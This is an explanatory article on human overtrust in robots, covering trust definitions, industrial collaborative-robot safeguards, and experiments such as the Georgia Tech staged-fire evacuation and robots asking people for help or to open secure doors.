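# Over-trust in robots, and why people working near them may accept safety risks to save time

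## What does it mean to trust a robot too much?

Overtrust in a robot means underestimating how likely it is to fail or act unsafely, and doing something dangerous as a result. The topic is part of human-robot interaction, a field between engineering and psychology, and it grew out of older research on autopilots and factory automation. Researchers have since studied overtrust with robots that guide people out of buildings, robots that ask strangers to let them through a locked door, and industrial arms that share a workbench with a human assembler. They have also studied a behaviour that can look like overtrust, in which people who work near robots sometimes break safety rules despite knowing the danger, because the safe way takes longer.

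A worker who steps into the path of a moving robot arm may think the arm will stop, or may doubt it but step in anyway because they are in a hurry. Different things would make the worker step back in each case, so the terms used should distinguish the two.

### Trust as an attitude and trust as a belief

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of trust in robots (Legler and Bullinger, 2025, *How to achieve human-centered automation*). Two definitions are common, and the difference between them matters for understanding over-trust.

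Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach his or her goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They use a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein to explain how this attitude leads to behaviour. Experience and information give a person beliefs about a machine. These beliefs shape the person's attitude, the attitude shapes an intention to use the machine, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. That behaviour is reliance, which means depending on a robot in practice, whatever one believes about it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because many things can stop trust from leading to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to switch it on, but run out of time or find that engaging it takes more effort than it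 saves.

Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, wanted a definition of trust that a robot's software could use in calculations. They define it as the belief that a robot (or a person) will act to reduce the risk one has taken by depending on it. A belief in this sense is evidence for an estimate of what the other party will do, and that estimate can be expressed as a number. Defining trust as a belief rather than an attitude helps in judging whether someone trusts too much, because a belief about a probability can be false, while it is less clear what would make an attitude false.

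Lee and See instead compare a person's trust in a robot with the robot's actual reliability, and call the match between the two trust calibration. They call trust that exceeds what the robot can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They use "resolution" to describe how finely trust follows changes in the machine. Someone whose confidence barely moves when a sensor goes from failing once a year to failing once a day has poor resolution, even if that confidence was about right to begin with. Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020) conclude in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that designers should calibrate trust rather than maximise it, and add that too little trust leads people to reject a useful robot.

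Compliance, which is narrower than reliance, means doing what a robot or its display instructs, such as turning left because a guide robot points left. Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, in *Overtrusting robots* (2021), consider it borderline overtrust because following a robot's suggestion is often harmless and sometimes wise, especially when the robot has better information than the person.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People can be complacent without having a strong opinion of the machine. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs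 when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Aroyo and colleagues distinguish this failure to check from overtrust, in which a person actively assumes that the system can do more than it can.

### The trust fall in numbers

Wagner and colleagues describe a decision to trust with an outcome matrix, a table from game theory that lists what each combination of choices is worth to a person. Their running example is the trust fall, a game in which one player leans backward and counts on a partner to catch her. She chooses first, without knowing what he will do. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that the results are worth this much to her:

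| | Partner catches her | Partner lets her fall |
|---|---|---|
| She leans back | 12 | 0 |
| She stands still | 6 | 6 |

By leaning back she puts at stake the difference between a catch and a fall, 12 − 0 = 12. Her risk is the sum of each possible loss L times its probability p:

R = Σ L · p

Only one thing can go wrong here, so the sum has a single term. If her partner misses one time in four, R = 12 × 0.25 = 3. She then compares R with θ, the most risk of this kind she will accept at this moment. Wagner and colleagues call θ her risk-aversion, but it is an upper limit, so she leans back if R is below it.

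The right ceiling depends partly on temperament, but for someone who cares only about the average result, the payoffs determine it. Standing still yields 6 for certain. Leaning back yields 12c on average, where c is the chance of a catch, so it is the better choice only if 12c > 6, or c > 1/2. When c is exactly 1/2, R equals 6, so this player's θ is 6. A more cautious player might set θ at 3 and lean back only when the chance of a catch exceeds three quarters.

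Overtrust, in this game, is believing that the chance of being caught is above one half when it is below. A player who believes the chance is 0.7 when it is really 0.3 expects to get 8.4 on average by leaning back, but gets 3.6. She could have had 6 by doing nothing. A player who believes the chance is 0.9 when it is really 0.7 also trusts her partner more than his reliability warrants, and is badly calibrated by Lee and See's measure, but she is still right to lean back. Her inflated opinion could show up in a questionnaire, but not in her behaviour.

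The threshold also depends on the stakes. Wagner and colleagues point out that falling onto soft grass and falling onto broken glass are different decisions. If grass raises the value of a fall from 0 to 4, leaning back is the better choice once the chance of a catch exceeds one quarter. If glass lowers the value to −30, the chance must exceed six sevenths. A person can therefore misjudge the risk by expecting grass where there is glass. One definition quoted by Aroyo and colleagues counts this as overtrust, since it includes underestimating the harm as well as underestimating the chance of failure. Legler and Bullinger use a narrower sense, an error about how likely the robot is to fail. This sense is easier to study because experimenters can set a robot's failure rate, whereas ethics boards limit how much harm volunteers can be exposed to.

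In this framework, depending on a robot counts as trust only under certain conditions. The result must depend on the partner if the player leans back, but not if the player stands still. The player must value a catch more than standing still, and standing still more than a fall, and must think a catch sufficiently likely. To find out whether ordinary readers share this idea of trust, Wagner and colleagues gave 128 people short stories based on different matrices. In 93% of answers about stories that met the conditions, readers agreed that the situation called for trust. For stories that did not meet them, agreement with the framework fell to 66%. The researchers single out as troublesome the stories in which the person had no control over the result, which many readers still called trust. In everyday language, people seem not to distinguish clearly between choosing to depend on someone and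 having no alternative.

### One act, several reasons

Suppose a lift has a faulty door sensor. The doors should reopen when something blocks them, but one time in five they keep closing. A commuter who has never seen lift doors fail puts an arm between them, sure that they will reopen. A courier who once bruised a wrist in this lift knows about the fault but does the same, because the next lift is four minutes away. A father does it because his small daughter has just walked in alone, and he does not notice the button on the wall that would hold the doors.

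The commuter overtrusts the doors and so puts the wrong probability in the matrix. The courier has the right probability but takes an accepted risk, a danger that a person recognises and takes anyway, for instance to save time. The courier either gains a lot by catching the lift or has a high tolerance for bruises. The father may have no opinion of the sensor; he acts because he sees no alternative. His matrix lacks a row for the safe option, which is on the wall but which he hasn't considered.

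A camera above the doors would record the same movement each time, because many combinations of probability, payoffs, tolerance for risk and available options lead to the same choice. Suppose the true chance of a catch in the trust fall is 0.4, which makes leaning back a poor bet at the original payoffs. Anna leans back because she believes the chance is 0.7. Beth correctly believes it is 0.4, but a side bet has made a catch worth 20 to her, so leaning back averages 8, compared with 6 for standing still. Clara leans back because the whole office is watching and she does not feel she can refuse. Wagner and colleagues mention this kind of social pressure and warn that an observer may infer trust from a decision that the person made only because they had no other option.

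Changing the situation is more informative than watching it. A sign on the lift about the faulty sensor would make the commuter pull back, but the courier would ignore it because he already knows about the fault. The courier would stop if a second lift were due in ten seconds. The father needs someone to point to the button.

Real cases mix the two. The courier may know about the fault and still think it much rarer than it is. *Managing human reliability*, guidance from a Western Australian regulator, treats rule-breaking as involving a judgement about risk, and that judgement can be wrong. Some definitions blur the distinction further. Aroyo and colleagues cite one in which a person overtrusts a robot by accepting a risk because they expect the robot to perform a function it cannot. "Accepting" is a poor choice of word, since the person has accepted a smaller risk than the real one. A better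 test is whether the person would still act if they knew the true probability, as the courier would and the commuter would not.

*Understanding human failure*, a sheet from a workplace safety toolkit, makes a similar distinction between errors, which are unintentional, and violations, which are deliberate. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, explains most deliberate rule-breaking as a rational response to working arrangements. One type it lists is "situational" rule-breaking, where nobody could get the job done by following the rules strictly. The father's case is somewhat different because he had a safe option and missed it, but the two situations may feel alike to the person who has to act.

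People can rely on a robot without trusting it. In online maze experiments by Wagner and colleagues, some people who said they did not trust a guide robot kept using it because they thought it was better than no guidance. The same researchers also discuss a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. During a staged fire, most participants followed the robot even though it had earlier led them the wrong way, and many of them had not noticed the exit sign. People who never saw a second way out may not have trusted the robot in any strict sense.

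Some definitions of trust require free choice, and factory workers can seldom choose whether to rely on a robot their employer has installed. Legler and Bullinger argue that trust still applies because these workers decide how to behave beside the robot, for example how closely to watch it. For most of the history of industrial robots, workers rarely had even that choice, because fences kept them away from the machines.

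### How robots left their cages

Industrial arms traditionally worked completely apart from people, as Story, Webb and colleagues (2022) note in *Do Speed and Proximity Affect Human-Robot Collaboration with an Industrial Robot Arm?* A fence kept workers out, and an interlock stopped the machine if someone opened the gate. Light curtains and pressure-sensitive mats could do a similar job by detecting anyone who came in. In a shared workspace, people and a robot work without a fence between them, so the people need other protection.

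OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual chapter written mainly for the US workplace safety regulator's inspectors, describes the main methods for making it safe to work close to a robot. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors detect an approaching person. The robot slows when the person enters an outer zone and stops before contact if they come closer. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps force and pressure low enough to avoid injury, either because the arm is light and weak by design or because sensors in its joints slow or stop it. The permissible force depends on the body part and on whether the arm bumps a hand that can move away or traps it against a fixture. Many installations combine these two methods, so the robot runs fast while nobody is near and slowly enough for harmless contact when somebody is. With hand guiding, the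 arm moves only while the worker steers it and holds down a control.

A 2016 specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots*, listed a monitored stop as a further method: the robot stands still with its power on while a person is in its space. OSHA treats this as a supplement to the other methods, not a substitute for them. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current international standard, incorporates most of the 2016 document. It avoids the phrase "collaborative robot" on the ground that only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, can be collaborative. The distinction matters for safety because a slow, light arm is more dangerous when it holds a knife. OSHA also warns that low-energy robots that look harmless can do very dangerous work.

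There are also rules, including written procedures for entering and leaving the robot's space, training, warning signs, and lines on the floor that mark where the arm can reach.

These protections depend on the worker's behaviour to very different degrees. A fence protects careless and careful people alike, provided that it has no gaps and nobody climbs it. A force limit does too, but only in the contacts that the designers foresaw. They must prevent contact with the face, temples and throat by other means, and a worker who leans in to look at a part may put their face where the designers expected a forearm. Speed and separation monitoring doesn't rely on good behaviour either, but it delays the work every time someone approaches, which a hurried worker may resent. Hand guiding depends on the worker by design, since the arm goes where the worker takes it. A painted line depends entirely on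 the worker, because it can't stop anyone who decides to step across or fails to see it. OSHA therefore ranks rules and protective clothing as the least effective safety measures, though it allows that they are sometimes the right choice. It wants employers to turn to them only after trying to design the hazard out and guard against what remains.

Where protection does depend on how people behave, their reasons matter. OSHA lists over-familiarity among the sources of accidents and calls it the most common problem when people programme, troubleshoot or maintain a robot. They know the machine so well that they put themselves in a hazardous position, which could be overtrust or complacency. OSHA also lists time pressure, meaning a deadline, quota, queue or payment that gives the worker a reason to avoid delay. It mostly describes things that rushed people overlook, such as a skipped maintenance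 step or a colleague standing in the wrong place, although time pressure also sounds like the courier's motive. Someone in a hurry may accept a danger knowingly or may not see it. In either case, an observer would record safety-critical behaviour, an action that exposes a worker to possible harm, such as continuing to work while the robot malfunctions.

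## Do people follow a robot in an emergency after it has led them wrongly?

The best-known evidence for overtrust in robots comes from a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a guide robot out of a smoky building minutes after watching it get lost. Everyone in the main experiment followed it, though the researchers had expected most to refuse, as most people had in their computer simulations.

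The robot had misled these people only by driving in circles and going into the wrong room. It gave no false information about where it was going. Only the researchers deceived anyone, by secretly steering the robot and not telling people to expect an alarm.

### The staged fire

The team recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students. They received $10, according to Wagner's slides about the project, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. They knew that they would follow a robot to a conference room, read an article there and answer questions about it. The researchers also told them that the study was testing how well the robot could guide people to a room, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*. The words "Emergency Guide Robot" on the robot's side were unlit at this stage.

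In the main experiment of Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot led 13 people directly to the conference room and 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one. Each volunteer then sat behind a closed door with a survey and a magazine article while the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm.

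When each volunteer opened the door, the robot was in the smoke. It now had red lights on and was pointing with two white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 volunteers went where the robot pointed, although they could also have left by the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

That figure covers only the people who left the conference room and made a choice. Ubergizmo (2016) reports that 30 people started, but the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and another two stayed in the room.

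The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. For several volunteers, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter said it had broken down. For six others, the robot pointed during the alarm to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Robinette gave the totals for all 42 volunteers to R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), and Gizmodo Australia reported what happened at the dark room. Subtracting the other groups' results from the totals gives only combined figures for the ten people in the "broken" and "immobilized" conditions.

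| What the robot did | People | Followed it | Waited with it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walked directly to the room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Took a roundabout route | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "Broken" or "immobilized" | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Pointed to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

(A later account by Wagner and colleagues has 27 of the 29 people with a faulty robot following it or standing by it. These totals make it 26.)

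The dark room is the clearest case of a bad decision. Two people squeezed past a couch to get in, and two more stood in the hallway beside the robot until the researchers fetched them. All six participants in that test said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. In the main experiment it is harder to say that anyone chose badly. The back exit was real, and the smoke was in the hallway the volunteers had come in through, so they had some reason to try another way out. As Gizmodo Australia pointed out, they may also have supposed that the robot knew where the fire was. Following a robot is a mistake only if the chance that it will lead people to safety is too low. Seeing it take a silly route to a conference room, but get there, gives people little evidence of how likely it is to find an exit.

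### The same test on a screen

Earlier simulations, some set in mazes and others in offices, had led the team to expect people to refuse to follow the robot. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. A good robot reached the exit within 30 seconds. Some participants instead got a robot that took 90 seconds, or one that drove to a corner without an exit and stopped. The robot behaved the same way in both mazes, though participants did not know this when they chose.

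Poor guidance cut the share of participants who said they had trusted the robot by 53%. Participants could agree that they had trusted it, disagree, or answer that trust had played no part, so the figure doesn't measure how strongly each person trusted it. Their answers matched their choices fairly well, with a correlation of 0.745, where 1 would mean that everyone who reported trust used the robot and nobody else did.

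The researchers dropped several other failures after pilot tests because people didn't recognise them as failures. One robot searched the whole maze except the place where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another kept driving into a wall near the exit, but participants didn't realise it was hitting anything. People in the published experiment therefore lost trust after failures they could easily see, and they might lose much less trust after a subtler fault.

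Some participants in the maze study could earn a bonus by getting out fast, while others had to imagine an emergency they would survive only by finding the exit in time. *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Wagner and Howard, 2015), an earlier report on the work, found that 50% of people in the emergency version reported less trust after the robot guided them poorly. Behaviour differed more between the two versions. According to Wagner and colleagues, decisions to follow the robot after one failure fell by 50% in the emergency but by only 30% when money was at stake.

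*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) used a virtual office that resembled the Georgia Tech corridor much more closely. A robot led each participant to a meeting room, either directly or with a detour through another room. Text on the screen then announced a fire alarm and gave the participant 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a sign pointed to another exit about as far away. Of the participants who had been led directly to the meeting room, 71% followed the robot, compared with 24% of those who had been taken on a detour. Across all versions of the experiment, most participants who ignored the robot went to the marked exit.

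This experiment mainly tested whether a robot could regain people's trust. In some versions, a speech bubble above the robot's head apologised for the slow trip or promised that it would be a better guide. These messages made no significant difference straight after the detour, but when they appeared during the alarm, people followed the robot about as often as one that had never gone wrong. The same was true of people who read "This exit is closer", although the exit was not really closer and nobody checked. An empty speech bubble did not help, so the effect was not simply due to the robot attracting more attention.

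Robinette and colleagues conclude that whether an apology or promise from the robot repairs trust depends on its timing. Their evidence is stronger for promises, because the difference between early and late apologies was not statistically significant. They also excluded anyone who could not identify the message afterwards, which helped reduce 450 usable submissions to 319. Everyone left in the message groups had therefore noticed what the robot wrote, while the groups without a message had no such filter. People in a real evacuation may not read a robot's speech bubbles so carefully. But the exclusions applied to both early and late messages, so they don't easily explain why only the late ones worked.

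### Why the corridor and the screen disagree

Luck is not a plausible explanation for all 13 people following the robot in the corridor experiment. If only 24% of people would follow after a detour, as in the virtual office, all 13 would do so about once in a hundred million attempts. But the experiment does not rule out that being led wrongly had some effect. If the true rate were 80%, all 13 would still follow about one time in eighteen.

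The simulations' results also differ from each other. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner (2021) reports a later virtual office in which 75% of people followed a robot that had made no mistake and 60% followed one that had. The mistake reduced following by 15 percentage points, compared with 47 in the earlier office. Yet people seem to have judged the robot's poor guiding similarly in both set-ups. In the earlier experiment, 64% of participants denied that the robot had done a good job, and in a pilot for the later set-up, 64% rated its performance as bad. Their opinion of its guiding was therefore not the only reason people stopped following the first robot.

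An obvious difference is that the robot in the corridor was physically there. This did not make its directions easier to understand, since Wagner describes tests in which people interpreted a robot's signals in a simulation, on video and in person, with little difference in the results. People also don't always follow a physical robot. In an evacuation test by another group, which Wagner cites, only about 12% did. Physical presence could still make it more awkward to walk away from a robot, but that is different from believing its directions.

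Urgency is another possible explanation. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people may trust a faulty robot more when they feel in danger, perhaps because they shift responsibility for the decision onto it. In the maze experiments, however, people facing the imaginary emergency were 15% less likely than those playing for a bonus to follow the robot in the first round, and they were quicker to stop following it after a failure. The maze emergency was a countdown on a screen, which is less alarming than smoke in a corridor. Mild urgency may make people think harder while real fear makes them stop thinking, but neither the maze nor the corridor experiments measured fear.

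The Georgia Tech team suspected that people saw the robot as an authority figure, because it had an official-looking sign and red lights and was the only thing in the corridor giving instructions. But the robot in the virtual office also had signs identifying it as an emergency guide, and three quarters of people stopped following it after a detour. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested the idea more directly in another simulation. After guiding people badly, their robot asked them to follow it again and gave a reason. 32% followed when the reason was "because I am an emergency robot" and 25% when it was "because I am a robot", a difference that was not significant. A claim to authority may help a robot a little, but not enough to explain why all 13 people followed the Georgia Tech robot after it had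 led them wrongly.

The kind of failure matters too, though the robot's failure was a detour in both the corridor and the virtual office. In the corridor experiment, the robot's mistakes before the alarm deterred hardly anyone, but when it pointed to a dark room during the alarm, two of six people left by the marked exit instead. Robinette, Li and colleagues wrote that errors during the emergency were the only thing they found that made people refuse to follow the robot. Perhaps the volunteers saw finding a conference room and finding an exit as separate skills. Wagner and colleagues doubt this, because most of the volunteers had noticed the earlier mistake. But people can notice that a robot is bad at one job without concluding that it will be bad at another.

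The way the researchers presented the choice may be the most important difference. In the virtual office, participants read in the fire announcement that they could take "ANY path" out and that their pay did not depend on their choice. The marked exit was in plain view. In the mazes, the researchers paused the experiment to ask participants whether they wanted a robot at all. Nobody told the volunteers in the corridor that they had a choice. They had agreed to take part in a study of a robot that guides people, they had already followed it once, and now it was pointing again. No experiment has varied this factor alone with a real robot and real smoke, so its weight is uncertain. But it does explain why people on a screen were much more willing to leave the robot, without assuming that people in the corridor had a higher opinion of it.

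### Was it overtrust?

Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, explained the result by saying that people seem to think robots know more about the world than the robots actually do. On this explanation, the volunteers overtrusted the robot and followed it because they overestimated its chance of being right. When the researchers asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they trusted it.

Wagner and colleagues doubt this answer. They think the volunteers concluded that they must have trusted the robot because they had followed it. In evacuation studies, Wagner has also found that people's accounts of their movements often conflict with the recordings. The 81% is therefore weak evidence of what the volunteers believed when they opened the door.

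One rival explanation is that the volunteers did not believe the fire was real. They gave the scenario low scores for realism, and several told the researchers they had thought the danger was part of the experiment. Others saw and smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. If there is no fire, a wrong turn wastes only a few minutes, so following even a poor guide carries little risk. Volunteers who doubted the fire would have been right about the stakes, and may have followed the robot knowing it was unreliable.

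Wagner and colleagues reply that people followed whether or not they found the scenario realistic. But everyone in the main experiment followed, so we can't check whether people who believed the scenario were more likely to refuse. The simulations provide a better objection to this explanation. People sitting at home knew there was no fire, and most of them still stopped following a robot that had guided them badly. Disbelief alone does not make people follow, so they must also have some reason to go along with the robot.

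The volunteers' relationship with the experimenters could have given them that reason. The 2016 paper suggests that they may have followed out of politeness, or because they thought they had to follow to complete the study. Some might also have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead anyone into danger. The two people who stood beside the robot until someone fetched them look more like participants waiting for instructions than people escaping a fire. But an experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and nearly everyone in the "broken" and "immobilized" conditions still followed it. Anyone relying on the experimenters' word should have been warier after that, unless they thought the lights and moving arms meant the robot was working again. The researchers did not measure trust in the experimenters separately, so this explanation remains open.

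The last competing explanation is that people saw no alternative to following the robot. Few volunteers noticed the exit sign, and most concentrated on the robot. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may narrow people's attention to the most obvious way out, here the way the robot was pointing. They concede that, if so, trust may have had nothing to do with why people followed it.

The marked exit was not hard to find, though. The volunteers had come in through that door, and Wagner's slides cite research showing that evacuees tend to leave the way they entered. When the robot pointed to the dark room, two people found the marked exit. So people could find it if they had a reason to look, but a robot pointing down an ordinary corridor didn't give them one.

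Stress and disbelief are also hard to reconcile as explanations. Wagner argues that the fight-or-flight response sets in only when people believe they may be in danger, yet several volunteers said they did not believe this. Stress may have narrowed some people's attention, while others were calmly playing along. The slides show a noticeable change on a scale of confusion, which would fit people who were unsure what was going on and followed the nearest available instruction.

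Participants in the experiment often complied with the robot and relied on it despite its poor record, but the experiment does not show how much of this came from a false belief about the robot. Overtrust is most plausible for the two people who climbed past the couch, because the robot's direction was obviously bad, but even they may have been finishing what they took to be the task. Wagner has continued to interpret the behavior as overtrust. The summary of a 2024 talk, *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies*, states that people tend to overtrust robots and rely on them when they should not.

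### Later evacuations

Wagner moved to Pennsylvania State University and staged more alarms there with real robots. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023), 112 people took part, alone or in groups, and 95% followed the robot to a more distant and less familiar exit. This supports one half of the Georgia Tech result, that people readily follow a robot they have no reason to doubt.

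*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes one condition in which a remotely controlled robot led each of 14 people to a task room without mishap. Four minutes after the person sat down to read, an experimenter set off the smoke alarms, and the robot turned to the door and gestured. Both exits had signs. Two of the 14 did not follow the robot, even though it had done nothing wrong. The participants were between 20 and 65 years old, so willingness to follow a robot is not limited to students. But the robot never led anyone wrongly before the alarm, so the experiment did not test whether people follow a robot after it has made a mistake. The direct comparison of good and bad guidance in a physical evacuation still appears to come only from the 26 people at Georgia Tech.

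Virtual reality is a compromise between staging an emergency in a real building and showing one on a screen. *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station* (2023) put nine people in a virtual space station with a free-flying robot called Astrobee. The participants reported a strong sense of being there, and all nine followed the robot. They also considered it a competent guide, so the result is little evidence of whether people would follow a robot that had failed.

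Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, designed strategies for a robot to use when evacuees do not comply. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) used a virtual fire alarm to study how robots should get out of people's way, for instance by moving into a niche in the corridor. Neither paper tests whether people follow a robot after it has led them wrongly.

The main reason to doubt that the Georgia Tech result applies to a real fire is that each volunteer came out of the conference room alone. In the later virtual office that Wagner describes, a crowd running the other way reduced the share who followed a faultless robot from 75% to 45%. When the robot had also made a mistake, fewer than 12% followed it. The crowd had a larger effect than the mistake. Fewer people also followed when robots stayed in place and passed them from one to the next, instead of going with them all the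 way to the exit. Only 27% followed these robots with no crowd and no mistake, and 3% with both.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues then tested ways to persuade people to follow the robot instead of the crowd. When a robot had made a mistake and gave no message, 12% of people followed it. When it said that it knew the closest exit, 44% did, although both exits were equally far away. The group that got no message came from the earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to get a message or not. A longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and added about seven seconds to the evacuation. The researchers see a danger in such messages, since a robot that is wrong about the exit could give the same explanation.

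## Do people also comply with faulty, unknown or deceptive robots outside emergencies?

People often do what a robot asks when nothing is urgent, even if it has just malfunctioned or they have never seen it before. In experiments, they have thrown away a friend's letters, held open a secure door and staked their winnings on one more round of a game. Panic can't explain this, since there was no emergency. But people usually had little to lose, so it's hard to tell whether they misjudged the robot or just didn't mind doing what it asked.

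The experiments also differed widely in how much reason people had to doubt the robot. Some robots made obvious errors. Others gave random advice, but people couldn't tell because they never learned the right answers. One was friendly for a hidden purpose. People who obeyed a robot after a visible error were therefore ignoring evidence against it, which people who followed random advice may not have had.

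### Odd requests from a robot in the house

In one early experiment, people moved books around with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video link. They readily cooperated with it in both cases, but were more likely to throw books away at its request if it was in the room. Adding 3-D information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer did not remove this difference. *The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were more persuasive in person than on a screen. These results support the idea that physical presence contributed to the obedience in the Georgia Tech corridor, although the robot with the books had not made a mistake first.

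In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested whether people would comply with odd requests from a robot that had visibly malfunctioned. Forty people came one at a time to a house run by the University of Hertfordshire, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, and a robot assistant met them instead. For some visitors the robot worked smoothly. For others it carried out the wrong option when they gave it a command, and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. It then asked each visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, and pick up the friend's laptop, log in with a password the robot supplied and look up a recipe.

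People who had met the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they complied about as often as the others. According to a University of Hertfordshire press release, *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. This figure is probably the share of requests that people carried out, because no whole number of people out of 40 gives 89.4%, but 143 out of 160 requests does, with four requests to each of 40 people.

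If so, it also settles a disagreement about the laptop. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) says that none of the participants breached digital privacy, but Salem and colleagues describe people following instructions that would have breached the friend's privacy. If all 40 had refused to log in, the share could not have exceeded 75%.

People's compliance depended more on what the robot asked for than on how well it worked. They were less willing to do things they could not undo, such as pouring orange juice into a plant pot, than things they could, such as throwing letters in a bin.

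*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015), a second paper on the same experiment, sorted the explanations that people gave for their decisions. Twenty-six of the 40 said something like "followed instructions", which the researchers called autopilot mode. Six expressed regret. Eight mentioned that they were in an experiment, and more may have had this in mind, because nobody asked about it directly. Some saw the robot as an extension of the researcher, and a few brought up Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who studied how far people would go to obey an experimenter.

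These explanations weaken the case for overtrust. The friend was imaginary, and the visitors had nothing of their own at risk. One reviewer of the original paper objected that trust requires the participant to have something at stake. Salem and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which ethics boards make hard to avoid.

Researchers can at least make it easier to refuse. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), the experimenters told people that the experiment was over before a short or tall robot came in with a tablet and invited them to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. The experimenters measured compliance by how many questions people agreed to answer. Complying took more time and effort than refusing, and participants had no reason to think the questionnaire was part of the task they had signed up for. The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* describes a different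 precaution. Its 30 participants knew from the start that a robot might interrupt them, for example to report that the oven was on, and that they could choose whether to act on it.

### Requests that people think are wrong

*Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, a doctoral thesis, describes an experiment called "Wicked Professor", in which a very human-like robot used its authority to press people into socially inappropriate acts. Most of them realised that the requests were morally wrong but eventually gave in, and they held the robot morally responsible. They gave way to pressure, rather than complying without thought or overestimating the robot's moral judgement.

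A robot at work might put people in a similar position by asking them to break a rule. *The Effect of Interdependence and Co-presence on Compliance with a Rule-breaking Robot*, a master's thesis, tested this in a virtual warehouse where participants sorted boxes by colour. When a box's colour was ambiguous, the robot asked them to do something the experiment's rules forbade. For some participants the robot was a teammate that brought them the boxes, and for others it did unrelated work nearby. Neither compliance nor hesitation differed significantly between the two groups. Participants' comments suggested that they mainly considered what made sense for the task. The instructions were also ambiguous, and compliance may have been too high in both groups for a difference to show. The rule did not protect anyone from injury, so the result is little evidence of whether workers would break a safety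 rule because a robot asked.

### A strange robot at a locked door

In March 2016, Booth and colleagues placed a small wheeled robot at the doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in or out. The passers-by did not know they were in an experiment, and a hidden operator steered the robot and chose its replies. In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, a fictional delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. It could get through only if someone held the door or pressed the button to open it, so nobody let it in by accident.

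| What the robot did | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter with a delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The robot was harmless, but the passers-by couldn't know that, and their homes and belongings were behind the door. Signs at the entrances told residents not to let strangers in. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents.

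Only 19% of people on their own let in the plain robot, so asking was usually not enough. When the robot was making a delivery, which gave it a plausible reason to be there, 76% let it in. Groups were much more willing than individuals to let in the plain robot, but the researchers did not assign people to groups, and friends coming home together may have been in a different mood from someone walking back alone.

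Booth and colleagues expected people to be more cautious about letting the robot in than letting it out. They report that individuals were "as likely" to do either, because the difference between the 19% who let it in and the 40% who let it out was not statistically significant. But with only 26 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Eight individuals and seven groups identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of these 15 helped it anyway. But the researchers counted concerns that people voiced in an interview afterwards, when the interviewer had just asked the helpers what had worried them, so some may not have thought of a bomb until then. Those who did think of it at the door either considered it very unlikely or knowingly took the risk.

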